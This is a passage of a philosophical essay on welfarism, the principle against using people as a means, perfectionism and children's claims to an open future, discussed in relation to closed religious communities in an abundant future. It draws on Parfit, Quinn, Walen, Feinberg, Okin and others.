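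Under Chang's proposal, which of two outcomes ranks higher can depend on whether a third is available, even if nobody would choose the third. Kaplow and Shavell call this absurd. Chang replies that rights which people can waive work like this, and uses Sen's example of a prudish man who agrees to read an improper book so that his lewd neighbour won't read it. If the neighbour had no way of getting the book, the prude would have no reason to agree. This is a good reply about bargaining, but it is less clear that how good an outcome is should depend on what people might have bargained for.

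Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Chang also argue that the proof does not establish full welfarism as many theorists define it. Full welfarism requires the same ranking method in every society, but without further assumptions the proof covers only choices within one society, whose members' preferences are fixed. Kaplow and Shavell accept this in their reply, *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2004), but call it irrelevant because the ideas of fairness they oppose already affect choices within a single society.

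For closed communities, the most important reply is that someone can accept a limit on action without making it part of how they rank outcomes. A man may think the world would be better if a convent closed and its nuns went home, and still think it wrong to burn the convent down. MacAskill (2025) notes in *Better Futures* that someone can hope for an outcome, and think it more valuable, while believing that it would be wrong to choose it. The proof concerns the scores that people give to outcomes, and someone who accepts a limit on action can score outcomes by welfare alone.

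Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *All Individuals May Be Made Worse Off Under Any Nonwelfarist Principle*, extend their claim to principles that guide choices. But the rule against making people worse off as a means partly escapes this claim, because it applies only when someone ends up worse off. If the baseline is doing nothing, an act that leaves everyone better off than that baseline cannot break the rule.

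The problem arises again when acts are combined. Suppose one act takes one unit of welfare from Anna to give Ben three, and another takes one from Ben to give Anna three. A rule against harming one person for another's greater benefit forbids each act, yet the two together leave each person two units better off. Huemer (2009), in *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, argues that such limits on action can make two acts wrong separately but permissible together, and that judging acts by their results is the most natural solution. Another solution is to ask Anna and Ben, who would presumably agree to the two acts together, but this is impossible if one of them is a baby.

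### Two limits within the view

Welfarists can have their own good reasons to leave people alone. Kaplow and Shavell accept that ideas of fairness are often useful guides to what raises welfare, and worth teaching for that reason. The same may be true of the rule that people should run their own lives. John Stuart Mill's classic argument for this rule, in *On Liberty* (1859), is that a person usually cares more about her own life than anyone else does and knows her own feelings and circumstances far better, so outsiders who interfere for her good will probably get it wrong.

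Mill applied this to the Mormons of Utah. He strongly disapproved of their polygamy, but he opposed any campaign to civilise them by force, as long as unhappy members could leave. He had no objection to opponents sending missionaries. He did not extend the argument to children or to societies he considered backward, which he thought could be ruled despotically if the aim was to improve them. Few liberals would now defend the second exception, which would let any reformer confident of improving the lives of the Sentinelese rule them without their consent.

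Very capable AI would weaken Mill's argument. A system that had talked with a woman every day for forty years might predict better than she could which life she would be glad to have lived. She also could not draw on her own experience to judge a life of a thousand years. But her advisers might have the wrong theory of welfare, and MacAskill thinks that people today should act as if they had almost no idea what the best futures would be like. This uncertainty supports telling her what people outside her community have found and letting her decide.

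The other limit is the small scale of the communities. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that flourishing across a galaxy could be billions of times more valuable than a future confined to the solar system. On a linear view, then, people could set aside the whole solar system for old ways of life and lose less than a billionth of the value of a well-used galaxy, so this view gives little reason to change a few homeschools. Small size protects the communities less on the bounded view that counts good and bad things separately, because even a little suffering could weigh heavily. But only real misery, such as a painful illness that the elders refuse to treat, would have this effect, not a life that is merely less good than another.

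The homeschools are a small share of the total, which is a good reason not to start a war over them. It is a much weaker reason to ignore a pupil whom outsiders could easily help, because her loss is just as large for her no matter how well the rest of the galaxy is doing.

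## The rule against making people worse off as a means

The means rule limits what people may do even to bring about a better outcome. Few people would dispute the online participant's example that it would be wrong to have wars in order to inspire poets. But several different rules forbid such wars, and a person who accepts one may have no reason to accept the others.

All of these rules owe something to Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1785 that people must treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. The word "merely" matters because people can use each other without doing anything wrong, as when a diner uses a waiter to get dinner and the waiter uses the diner to get a tip. Kant's example of a wrongful use is a man who borrows money on a promise that he doesn't intend to keep. Kant wrote that the lender cannot possibly agree to this treatment.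 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* explains that Kant allowed no exceptions to the ban on such uses, but did not think that obeying it was enough. For example, a man who shows contempt for a stranger wrongs her without using her for anything.

Philosophers disagree about why the lender cannot agree to the lie. Christine Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill think it is because the lie gives him no chance to refuse. In *What We Could Rationally Will*, Parfit (2004) objects that this view condemns too many acts. He imagines a woman who asks whether a man called Grey is a murderer. If she learned the truth, she couldn't hide it from Grey, who would then kill her too. A lie would save her life, and she would agree to it if there were a way to ask her. Parfit takes Kant to mean that people should treat others only in ways to which the others could rationally consent if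 they knew the facts. Someone trapped in rubble could rationally agree to lose a leg so that rescuers can save a stranger's life, but the stranger could not rationally agree to die to save the leg.

### Four rules that are easy to confuse

The means rule forbids making people worse off as a means. Kant's rule forbids treating people merely as means, and another rule forbids harming them as a means. The strictest of the four rules forbids making anyone worse off at all.

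Parfit describes a gangster who sees other people as tools and would injure any of them if he benefited. When he buys coffee, he treats the seller like a vending machine, which he would also smash if that were worth the trouble. He treats her merely as a means, but he pays for the coffee, and she is better off than if he had stayed at home. Parfit also describes bandits who held up his mother's boat on a Chinese river in the 1930s. Their principles allowed them to take only half of anyone's property, so they let her choose whether to give up her engagement ring or her wedding ring. They made her worse off as a means of enriching themselves, but because they observed a moral limit in how they treated her, Parfit denies that they treated her merely as a means.

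Harming someone also differs from making her worse off. A dentist presses on a patient's gum until it hurts, using the pain to locate an abscess. She harms him briefly as a means, but he ends up better off than if she had left him alone. Suppose, by contrast, that a teacher keeps a gifted girl out of the advanced class because her presence raises the standard of the ordinary one. The girl learns as much as she did last year, so many people would hesitate to say that he harms her. But she is worse off than she would be in the advanced class, and if that is the baseline, he breaks the means rule, because he keeps her back in order to raise the ordinary class's standard.

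Nobody could live by a rule against ever making anyone worse off. A woman who marries the man her friend hoped to marry may leave her friend worse off, but the friend's disappointment does nothing to bring about the marriage.

The means rule also misses some wrongs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a salesman threatens to tell the office that his manager is a lesbian unless she gives him the latest list of customers. Almost everyone already knows, company policy entitles him to the list, and she takes the threat for a bad joke and gives him the list. She is no worse off, but some philosophers think he has wronged her by trying to use her. Others think he has only revealed a bad attitude.

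### Exploiting a person and removing an obstacle

To apply the means rule, one has to know when a loss serves as a means, which is harder than it looks. Much of the work on this problem concerns the doctrine of double effect, usually traced to Thomas Aquinas. Under this doctrine, someone may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even where causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. In a standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, a tactical bomber attacks a military target knowing that some civilians will die, while a terror bomber kills the same number of civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. Under the doctrine, the terror bombing is wrong, and the tactical bombing is permissible only if the target is important enough to justify the deaths.

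Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the terror bomber doesn't strictly need anyone to die. He only needs the civilians to look dead until the war is over, and his plan would work just as well if they all then came back to life. In a story by Philippa Foot, a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, the water is rising, and the cavers trapped behind him have a stick of dynamite. They could similarly claim that they only want to blast him out of the way, and that his death is a side effect. Foot thought this ridiculous, but it is hard to say how close a harm must be to what someone aims at before it counts as part of the aim.

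Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, avoids this difficulty by asking whether the agent means to affect the victim, not whether he means to harm her. On his version, an act needs an especially strong justification if the agent deliberately involves someone in something because her involvement is useful to him, and she is harmed as a result. The terror bomber's act needs this justification because he wants his bombs to fall on civilians, whether or not he also wants them dead.

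Quinn also distinguished agents who benefit from a victim's presence from agents who remove a victim who is in the way. The terror bomber is the first kind, because he needs people in the city to bomb. The trapped cavers are the second, since they could have walked out if the fat man had never joined them. Quinn thought it harder to justify benefiting from someone in this way than removing him. He objected to the terror bomber's presumption that other people are available for his purposes. A concert usher who pushes a spectator aside to reach a falling child is a mild case of removal, and it sounds wrong to say that she uses the spectator.

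Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) criticise the distinction in *Quinn on Double Effect*. They imagine a box containing a bomb next to some valuable books in a library. In one version, a man saves the books by sending Mary, who knows nothing about the bomb, to carry the box away, and the explosion kills her. In the other, he moves the box himself to the table where Mary is reading, and the explosion kills her there. He uses Mary only in the first version, but Fischer and colleagues think that the two killings are equally hard to justify and show equal disrespect. They are surely right about the disrespect. But saving some books could not come close to justifying either killing, so the example is a poor test of whether using someone makes an act harder to justify. A better test would involve an aim that might justify a death, such as saving five lives.

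In *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, McMahan (1994) keeps Quinn's main idea but changes its limits. A court that summons a juror restricts her freedom because her presence is useful, yet it does nothing wrong. Quinn would say the court violates none of her rights, and that using someone matters only when it makes the violation of a right worse. McMahan thinks this view excuses too much. He describes a passer-by who could give first aid to an injured man but leaves him to die so that two of her friends can have his organs. She could permissibly have kept away to avoid the small risk of catching a fatal disease from his blood, so he may have no right to her help. But keeping away to get his organs seems much worse.

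McMahan therefore applies the doctrine whenever an agent intends an effect on another person and believes that the effect is bad for her or will bring her a significant harm or a high risk of one. McMahan then asks whether anything cancels the objection. For example, the person may have consented, be guilty of something that makes the harm permissible, or have a duty to do what the agent intends for her, as the juror does.

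These repairs suggest a more exact version of the means rule. Someone breaks it if he deliberately affects a person, or lets something happen to her, because this serves his aim, and he knows it will leave her worse off than in the stated baseline. He does not break it if her consent or something similar cancels the objection. Removing an obstacle can break the rule under this version, but if Quinn is right, doing so is easier to justify.

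### What "merely as a means" explains

Many philosophers think that using people in these ways is wrong because it treats them merely as means. Robert Nozick thought that people may not be sacrificed for others' ends without their consent, because they are ends and not merely means. Parfit accepts that many such acts are wrong but rejects this explanation.

Parfit holds that whether someone treats another merely as a means depends partly on what he would have done if the facts had been different. A scientist who would inflict any amount of pain on her laboratory animals for slightly better data treats them merely as means, even during an experiment that happens to be painless. A scientist who accepts worse data to spare her animals pain still uses them as means, but not merely as means.

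He then imagines a person who is about to be killed by a faulty machine. This person can survive, but completely paralysed, by doing something that makes a bystander, Blue, lose one finger. He can escape unhurt if she loses a second finger. This person believes that only saving a life could justify such an injury, so he takes one finger and accepts the paralysis. He has harmed Blue, without her consent, as a means of saving himself. But if he had seen her merely as a means, he would have taken both fingers.

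Parfit applies the same reasoning to runaway trains. Most people think that a bystander may divert a train from a tunnel with five people in it to a tunnel with one, but may not save the five by dropping a woman from a bridge in front of the train to trigger its brake. Yet if the bystander would have thrown himself in front of the train to save her, had he been near enough, he would not be treating her merely as a means. Parfit adds that she could rationally choose to die for the five, so the act also passes the test of rational consent. Dropping her may still be wrong, but for some other reason.

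Parfit instead proposes that harming people without their consent is wrong unless the harm is the only way to achieve some good aim and is not too great in proportion to that aim. On this principle, the gangster may bruise a stranger's leg if he must do so to save his child's life, however little he cares about the stranger. Someone might also be permitted to kill one innocent person to prevent a nuclear explosion that would kill a million.

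This argument succeeds against the phrase "merely as a means", but it is weaker against the means rule, which does not depend on the agent's attitudes. The bandits broke that rule despite their scruples, and so did the person who took Blue's finger. The bruised leg and the nuclear explosion do show that the rule cannot be absolute. The legal philosopher Victor Tadros, who defends a version of it, accepts this. He thinks that using someone as a means multiplies the weight of the harm done to them, and he would allow killing one person as a means of saving a million.

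### Whether intentions matter

T. M. Scanlon raised a different doubt in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He argued that an agent's intention rarely settles whether an act is permissible, though it often affects what people should think of the agent. Someone deciding whether to divert a train should consider the people on the tracks, and it would be strange for a friend to advise her that the answer depends on her motives. On Scanlon's view, the terror bomber acts wrongly because frightening a government is not the kind of reason that can justify killing civilians, whatever he intends. Scanlon allowed some exceptions, in which an intention changes what an act expresses or what other people may expect. For example, a nephew who visits his rich aunt only in the hope of an inheritance misleads her about what his visits mean.

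Tadros takes the other side in *The Ends of Harm* (2011). In *Wrongdoing Without Motives*, Walen (2012) describes the dispute as being about whether the means rule concerns the agent's plan or the part the victim actually plays in bringing about the good result. Tadros thinks it concerns the plan. He regards an act as permissible if someone with proper motives could do it. Such a person could divert a train while merely foreseeing that one man will die, but nobody could knowingly drop someone in front of a train to stop it without intending to use her.

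The difficult case is a bystander who diverts the train because she hates the man on the side track and is glad of the excuse to kill him. Tadros holds that she acts impermissibly. Walen replies that she does exactly what a decent person may do, and saves five people, so it is implausible to equate her with a murderer. Tadros suggested to him that her act is less serious because a well-motivated person could perform it. But Walen points out that she and the well-motivated bystander share only the physical act and its causes and effects, and Tadros's account was supposed to rest on intentions. Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, had made a related objection to Quinn, that people can perform apparently permissible acts for the very reasons he found offensive.

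In *The Means Principle*, Larry Alexander reads the rule as restricting the causal means by which people may achieve good results, whatever their intentions. This reading handles the hateful bystander easily but has trouble with omissions. McMahan's passer-by does nothing for the injured man whether she fears infection or wants his organs, and the difference between the two cases seems to lie in her reasons. *The scope of the means principle* (2021) likewise argues that harmful omissions are a problem for the philosopher Jonathan Quong, who also holds that intentions are irrelevant to permissibility. Intentions probably matter most when someone could permissibly have done nothing.

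### Why being used might be worse

If the rule is about causes, its defenders have to say why a victim's place in a chain of causes should matter. One answer, in Walen's *Transcending the Means Principle* (2014), compares what happens with what would have happened if the victim had not been there. Without the man on the side track, the bystander would have saved the five. If his claim not to be killed prevailed, they would lose a rescue they would otherwise have had. Without the woman on the bridge, the five would have died, so her refusal to be used takes nothing from them. A claim that takes nothing from other people can reasonably be much stronger than one that would leave them to die. The same comparison separates Quinn's terror bomber, who needs his victims, from the cavers, who would have been safe without theirs.

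Walen later decided that imagining the victim's absence gave the wrong answer in some cases. Walen (2021), in *In Defense of Patient-Centered Theories of Deontology*, asks instead what an agent may count as part of her "toolkit". Her own time and effort belong in it. The railway company's switch also belongs in it in an emergency, because using it puts little burden on the company and the five people's lives depend on it. Another person's body may belong in it if the burden on that person is slight and the benefit great, but not if the burden would be grave, since nobody is a mere tool for producing other people's welfare.

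Property can work in the same way. A doctor could save five patients with a drug that belongs to Bryson, who needs all of it to stay alive. Walen thinks she is not permitted to take it, even though his death would not help her save the five. But she may take it if she can replace it before he becomes gravely ill. On this view, the hateful bystander commits a wrong by acting on a disrespectful reason, but that wrong is separate from murder and less serious.

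S. Matthew Liao and Christian Barry object that this merely restates the means rule. Walen answers that it explains the rule by showing that some claims restrict what others are free to do, while other claims determine what is theirs to use. Steinhoff (2019) is not convinced by an earlier version of the theory, and concludes that nobody has yet given a reasonable rationale for the means rule or for double effect. The toolkit idea assumes that a person's body is not a public resource. A determined critic will reject that assumption, but it is at least as plausible as anything the critic could use to argue against it.

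### A war for the sake of poems

Suppose a king starts a war because his country has had no great poetry for a century. The soldiers and civilians who suffer on both sides are worse off than they would have been in peace, and probably some of the poets are too. Wilfred Owen, perhaps the best-known English poet of the First World War, died in action a week before it ended.

The king needs the soldiers to suffer. Owen wrote that his subject was war and the pity of war, and a war that hurt nobody would have given him nothing to pity. The soldiers' losses are therefore a means to the poems, as a shopkeeper's bruises are a means to a gang leader's income. McMahan's version of the doctrine doesn't let the king excuse the deaths as a side effect on the grounds that the poets only have to believe soldiers are dying, because he knows what real battles do. The war also fails Parfit's test if actors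 with fake wounds would inspire the poets just as well, since it then isn't the only way to get the poems.

The king might have ample grounds for fighting back against an invader, but fight only because he hopes for an epic. Scanlon could say that the war is permissible even though the king is contemptible. Walen could add that acting on such a motive is itself a lesser wrong. Tadros seems committed to saying that the king may not fight for this reason, although a king with better motives could fight the same war. Scanlon and Walen have the more plausible view, since the invaded citizens need defending and would gain nothing from waiting for the king's motives to improve.

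Consent could change the verdict. Fischer and colleagues note that a commander in a justified war deliberately sends his soldiers into battle, where some die, but presumably he does not violate their rights. On McMahan's account, this would be because they consented or have a duty to defend their country. Neither reason helps the king much, because men who enlisted to defend their homes haven't agreed to die for an anthology, and nobody has a duty to do so. Even informed consent may not be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a mother who agrees to become a rich man's slave in return for excellent schooling for her children. She knows what she is agreeing to, and he makes no threats, but many people think that he exploits her. Abundance would remove that kind of pressure. If everyone on both sides then freely joined a war for the sake of art, it would resemble a deadly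 sport. It might still be wrong, but it would not break the means rule.

Suppose the king compensates a wounded conscript so fully that his life goes as well overall as it would have in peace. The conscript is no worse off, so the king has not broken the means rule. But the king has still forced him to fight and harmed him as a means. Most people would think this wrong, which suggests that the loss of welfare is not their only objection to such wars. The king also cannot compensate a soldier who dies, because a pension for the soldier's widow does nothing for the soldier.

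Finally, the war may be happening anyway. Owen did not start the war he wrote about, and a poet who describes a dead comrade doesn't make him worse off. The poet benefits from the war without using its victims, much as a runner who enjoys a stranger's singing benefits from the stranger without using him. It would be different if a government could make peace but let the fighting go on for another winter because the poems were so good. Like the passer-by who wants the organs, it would let people suffer a loss because the loss was useful. This version is closest to the case of closed communities, since outsiders who want a community to survive usually let something continue rather than start it.

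### Great works and ordinary lives

Some people would defend the king. Perfectionism here means the view that society should promote human excellence in art, science and culture, even if this lowers many people's welfare. Friedrich Nietzsche defended an extreme version in his 1872 essay "The Greek State", arguing that a great culture needs a majority who toil so that a few are free to create, and that slavery therefore belongs to the essence of culture. He would accept more misery for the toilers if this made great art possible. He also linked the battlefield to the work of art, and thought war was as necessary to the state as slaves were to society.

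On this account, the toilers are worse off than they would be in a more equal society, and their labour makes the artists' leisure possible. This arrangement clearly violates the means rule. The argument for slavery would lose its main premise in a world where nobody has to work to live, but the argument for the king's war would survive, because people may still have to grieve for there to be poems about grief.

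John Rawls criticised perfectionism in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He called the claim that Greek philosophy and art justified ancient slavery highly perfectionist. He asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own religion, talents or tastes. He argued that they would not agree to promote excellence at the expense of liberty, because they might turn out to care about different things and might lose the freedom to practise their religion. Rawls did not deny that some works are better than others, but he thought that people who love opera should generally pay for it themselves, and that the state may not tax everyone for it just because opera is valuable in itself. Stanley Cavell later argued that Rawls had misread Nietzsche. He read the passage Rawls quoted, which comes from a different essay, as a call for each person to strive towards a better self, but "The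 Greek State" is hard to read that way.

Rawls's argument doesn't depend on the means rule, since people choosing in this way would reject slavery even if it were only a side effect of high culture. His argument is also stricter than the means rule needs to be. A small tax for an opera house may leave a man who hates opera slightly worse off as a means to other people's music, but few would call it an outrage. Parfit and Walen allow small burdens for the sake of important benefits. A moderate perfectionist can therefore support the opera house and still condemn the war.

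### The utilitarian reply

Utilitarians object to the king's war because it would almost certainly destroy more welfare than the poems could create. Critics answer that utilitarians would have to support the war if the poems created more welfare than it destroyed, and therefore see the soldiers as mere means. Chappell (2023), in *The Mere Means Objection*, replies that a person whose interests count fully and equally is not a mere means. A utilitarian would give up goods of her own to spare the victim if the victim's gain were large enough, and nobody does that for a tool. When friends draw lots for an unpleasant chore, the loser ends up worse off than the others but counts just as much.

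Chappell gives a similar reply to Frances Kamm, who thinks it unfair to favour people because they are useful. Suppose there is enough medicine to save either two children or one pharmacist, who would then make more and save three other children. Kamm would say that choosing the pharmacist treats people merely as means, because it decides against the two children because they cannot save anyone. Chappell answers that the pharmacist's own life gets no extra weight, and that the three other children matter as well. The means rule doesn't condemn this choice either, because the two children's deaths don't help save anyone.

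Chappell's reply rebuts the charge that utilitarians see people as mere means, for much the same reasons as Parfit's argument, but it doesn't rebut the means rule. A conscientious king could count every soldier's welfare in full, weigh it against the pleasure of a billion readers over a thousand years, and go to war with real regret, but he would still have used the soldiers. They also differ from the friends who drew lots, because the friends took part in a fair draw, while the king knew from the start that the soldiers would be harmed and the readers would get the poems.

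Utilitarians can still ask why being used should matter so much. Someone killed as a side effect still dies, and Parfit points out that the woman on the bridge would have no reason to prefer that kind of death. It can seem strange to let five people die over a distinction that makes no difference to the victim. The best answer is that the rule is meant to limit what other people may treat as theirs to use, not to make deaths less bad. A person can have a strong interest in that limit even if being used would make her death no worse. Whether the limit is worth the lives of four more people is a hard question. The king's war doesn't raise it, because his country doesn't need the poems to survive.

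## The view that children's claims set the limit

Consent can remove the objection to using someone, but a girl born into a strict community has never consented. Many liberals therefore distinguish between what adults may choose for themselves and what they may choose for their children. On this view, a farmer may do without electricity, a university education and the medicine that would let him live for centuries, but he may not bring up his daughter so that she has no real chance of living differently.

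The proposal could end some religious communities, even though it seems to leave both the farmer and his daughter free. The Old Order Amish gain almost all their members by birth, whereas a convent can recruit adults. If too many young Amish chose to leave, their community would die out without anyone closing it.

### Three claims a child might have

The daughter might claim three things from the adults around her. The first is basic welfare, which includes food, safety, medical care and affection. The second is true information about the world, including the fact that other people live differently and that she may join them one day. The third is to reach adulthood still able to take up more than one way of life.

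Meeting one of these claims does not guarantee the others. A boy in a loving home where nobody mentions evolution has basic welfare but lacks some true information. A girl may know all about the outside world and still have little choice at eighteen, because she can't do arithmetic or speak the language people use there. Another girl may go to an excellent school but be miserable at home.

Hardly anyone denies that children have a claim to basic welfare, though devout parents may think it includes knowing God. These parents can also appeal to the claim to true information, because if God exists, a school that never mentions him leaves out the most important fact there is. But this argument supports telling children more, and gives parents no reason to hide what other people believe.

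### Feinberg's rights held in trust

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the best-known account of children's claim to choose their own way of life as adults in "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980). He wrote that adults and children share some rights, such as the right not to be assaulted, while others, such as the free exercise of religion, belong only to people who can decide for themselves. Children have their own rights to the care they depend on. They also have what Feinberg called rights-in-trust, which are adult freedoms that others must protect for the child until she is old enough to use them.

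Adults can violate such a right long before the child could exercise it. A two-month-old baby can't walk down a pavement, but anyone who cut off her legs would already have violated her right to do so later. Feinberg thought schooling could do something similar. If a boy's education fits him for only one way of life, such as that of a pious Amish farmer, he will find it hard to become an engineer, a doctor or a lawyer.

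Feinberg was less clear about which options must stay open. In some passages he wanted children to reach adulthood with as many opportunities as possible, and in others he objected only to closing "certain key options". Millum's *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* distinguishes a strong reading, which requires keeping open every choice that adults are free to make, as far as feasible, from a moderate one, which requires only a reasonable range. A weak reading protects only a child's growth into someone able to make decisions. Most philosophers who cite Feinberg mean the moderate reading.

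Millum argues that Feinberg's method leads to the strong version of the child's right to an open future. Feinberg starts from the freedoms adults have and saves each one for the child to use later, but each freedom covers an enormous number of choices, and the method doesn't rank them. Freedom of political speech, for example, protects publishing newspapers and broadcasting on television, and parents who had to equip a child to do all of that would soon run out of money.

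The right might instead forbid parents to close options but not require them to pay for any. But Millum imagines a sect that admits only people baptised as infants, whose leader offers to baptise Graeme's baby daughter at home, free of charge. Graeme refuses, so she can never join. Under the strong reading he has violated her right to an open future, so even an atheist would have to accept the baptism. In another of Millum's cases, Shamina takes a good job in a different city, although her son's new school has no music lessons and teaches one fewer language. It is hard to believe either parent has wronged their child.

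Abundance would solve part of this problem. Shamina's son could have any tutor he liked, and if he lived for a thousand years, he could take up the violin at two hundred. Graeme's problem would remain, because it doesn't depend on money or time.

### Why no upbringing keeps everything open

Some ways of life are available only to people who grew up in them. A girl raised among the Amish knows what it is like to grow up sharing a dialect, a faith and a daily routine with almost everyone she knows. A girl raised in Chicago can move to an Amish settlement at eighteen, but she can't acquire that childhood. The city offers many more options, but not everything the settlement offers. A policy of giving each child the most options therefore favours one kind of childhood over another.

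Upbringing also shapes the person who will later do the choosing, which Feinberg found close to paradoxical. He accepted that heredity and early surroundings give a child a bent before anyone has thought about her education, and he advised parents to respect it from then on. At one point he imagined an ideally neutral state that would let the largest and most random assortment of influences work on her. But random influences would still shape her, and no sensible parent would choose a baby's companions at random. Millum adds that a shy child often gains from practice at being with other people, and that parents who declined to shape their child's moral feelings would be failing her.

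Claudia Mills made the best-known case against the ideal of an open future in a 2003 article. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights and Obligations of Parents*, she thinks that steering a child is unavoidable and that whether a future looks open depends on who is looking. Outsiders notice that Amish children will not become scientists, while the Amish see a choice between farming, blacksmithing, woodworking and other things. Mills would rather describe options as encouraged or discouraged than as open or closed. She also thinks that Feinberg cares too much about the future adult and too little about the child's life now.

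Mills's point about childhood is a good one, and it matters more if the child will die at eighty while her neighbours live on. Her point about perspective proves less, because an Amish elder and a Chicago teacher can agree that a boy who has never learned algebra is unlikely to become an engineer, even if they disagree about whether this is a loss. Her own terms also leave room for a limit, since parents can discourage a way of life without making it practically impossible.

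Millum's deeper objection is that the right does not follow from adult freedoms. A girl will be entitled to choose her religion as an adult, but that doesn't show that nobody may choose one for her while she is a child. Respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If Amitabh agrees today to lend his pen, Bailu may borrow it, even if Amitabh would refuse tomorrow. A baby has not yet made any decisions to respect. The example of the severed legs is also misleading, because cutting off a child's legs would be a terrible wrong even if the child was never going to walk.

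Millum (2025), in *No right to an open future*, concludes that children have no distinctive right to an open future, and that whatever is sound in the idea can rest on their interests or on other, uncontroversial rights. He is probably correct about the logic. But an interest can be strong even if no special right protects it, and a person has a strong interest in not discovering at twenty that others have made it impossible for her to live outside her community. Given Millum's criticism, people who use the phrase "open future" have to say which options matter and why. A defensible list might be short: reading, arithmetic, the common language, good health and the knowledge that she is allowed to leave.

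Such a right also cannot forbid parents to shape what their children want. Millum points out that adults have no right that others refrain from influencing their preferences, so there is no such right to hold in trust for children. A mother who explains why she thinks whisky is bad for people does nothing wrong, whereas hypnotising someone to dislike it without his consent would be wrong because of the method. Brainwashing a child is worse still, because it damages her ability to think. This distinction matters for closed communities, where many young people stay because they love the life they know. It would allow bedtime prayers but not an AI companion designed to make doubt feel unbearable.

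### Daughters and special exemptions

In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, the lead essay of a 1999 book, Susan Moller Okin asked who benefits when a state helps a culture survive. She described a tension between promoting women's equality and preserving minority cultures, and argued that defenders of these cultures focus on differences between groups and overlook differences of power within them. According to The Hedgehog Review's *Women and Moral Diversity*, she also accused them of ignoring the private sphere. That omission is serious because girls learn at home what the people around them expect of women.

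Some critics accused Okin of wanting to wipe cultures out. In *Susan Okin Responds*, she denied this and said she opposed special rights meant to guarantee a culture's continuation. If its members simply use their individual rights, their choices will largely decide whether the culture stays the same, changes or disappears. Her position thus allows a strict congregation to exist but rules out giving its elders legal powers over the young.

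Women who are content with their role raised a harder question. The legal scholar Robert Post had suggested that Orthodox Jewish women might see their role as different from men's but equal in dignity. Okin replied that Orthodox men thank God each morning for not making them women, and she asked readers to imagine a group whose lighter-skinned members gave thanks for not being darker. She concluded that any woman who thought herself equal in such a setting was seriously deluded. The comparison is uncomfortable, but her conclusion is too quick, because a woman who has said the daily prayers for fifty years may know more about what they mean in her life than someone who has only read them.

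Parekh's *Varied Moral World* gives a better example of what outsiders can miss. Several Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands freely chose to wear the headscarf, partly to reassure their parents that school would not corrupt them and partly to show white boys how they wished to be treated. French feminists who saw only subordination missed that the girls were using a tradition to change it.

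Okin knew that young women disagreed among themselves about the headscarf, so she argued that before a state grants a group any special rights, it should talk to the group's women, especially the younger ones, separately from its spokesmen. An older woman has already built her life around the rules, and her standing may depend on having raised her granddaughters to keep them. This advice is useful even to someone who rejects Okin's view of Orthodox Judaism, since it doesn't assume what the young women will say.

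The British political theorist Brian Barry reached similar conclusions in *Culture and Equality* (2001) by thinking about law. He was suspicious of the common practice of exempting minorities from general rules, arguing that usually either the reasons for a rule are good enough to apply it to everybody or the objections are good enough to drop it. He would let adults run their associations by very illiberal rules if they joined freely and could leave. Children did not choose to join and cannot leave, so on his approach a state that thinks ten years of schooling essential for a Baptist's child needs an unusually good reason to accept eight for an Amish one.

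An obvious reply to Barry's dilemma is that the same rule can slightly inconvenience one family and force another to give up its religion. That is a reason to weigh the burden on the parents, but it doesn't show that the child needs less.

### Whether parents may raise a child in a religion at all

Matthew Clayton argues in *Justice and Legitimacy in Upbringing* (2006) that parents should not enrol their child in a religion, whereas everyone discussed so far would let them take her to church. Many liberals think a state should not impose any contested view of the good life, because it has great power over people who never agreed to live under it. Parents have even greater power over someone who never agreed to be their child, so Clayton thinks they should observe the same limit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he applies it to secular doctrines too, so humanists may not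 enrol their children either. In his view, parents may still teach generosity and a sense of justice, and they may invite a child into their faith once she can consent or can form her own idea of a good life.

Clayton's claim goes well beyond Feinberg's. Suppose a couple baptise their son and take him to Mass every week, and he becomes a thoughtful adult who could easily leave. Feinberg would have little objection. On Clayton's view the parents still wronged him because they enlisted him in a project he hadn't chosen, as they would have by signing him up for a political party at birth.

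The comparison with government is weakest on personal convictions, because children live with their parents' beliefs every day, while citizens can flourish without knowing what officials believe. The political philosopher Adam Swift builds on this difference in *Parents' Rights, Children's Religion*, where he asks why children should be raised by parents rather than, say, competent robots or a well-run state nursery. He answers that children need a loving and somewhat spontaneous relationship with particular adults who also have authority over them. Without it, they may never develop the self-control and trust in others that independent judgement requires. Parents who hid their faith would have to watch themselves so closely that they would spoil the relationship.

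Swift lets parents say grace, keep food laws and answer questions honestly, even if they know this will influence their child. But they may not act with the aim of making the child a believer. He also rejects the idea that parents' authority rests on their interest in extending themselves into the future or expressing themselves through a child, because that would make the child a means to the parents' ends.

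Devout parents can agree with him about that and still object to his limit. A mother who fears for her son's soul wants him to believe for his own sake, not as a way to express herself. Swift concedes that she can't entirely set this fear aside without withholding some of the love her son needs. His line also depends heavily on intention. One father takes his daughter to Mass to share something he loves, another takes his daughter so that she will believe, and the two girls may have the same childhood. Scanlon's doubts about judging acts by their intentions apply here too. It seems better to judge an upbringing by what the child can learn and do than by what the parents intend.

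In *The Case for Restricted Perfectionism in Upbringing*, Chris Mills (2023) disputes the comparison between families and states from within the same liberal tradition. He argues that parents should be free to shape their children's values while the state stays neutral. This position fits ordinary practice much better than Clayton's rule does, and it is easier to defend in a society where children meet many adults besides their parents.

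### Defences of a religious upbringing

The political theorist Shelley Burtt agrees with Swift about where parental authority comes from. He quotes her view that parents' authority over children should go only as far as "making up the deficits that legitimate their subordination". But Burtt counts moral and spiritual guidance among the things that children need. In essays from the 1990s, including "In Defense of Yoder", she argued that schools should generally accommodate religious parents, who are trying to meet those needs. She also argued that a religious education can teach a child to think. A teenager who learns to examine her conscience, argue about a difficult text and refuse to go along with her friends has practised a good deal of independence, even if she doesn't find every religion equally tempting.

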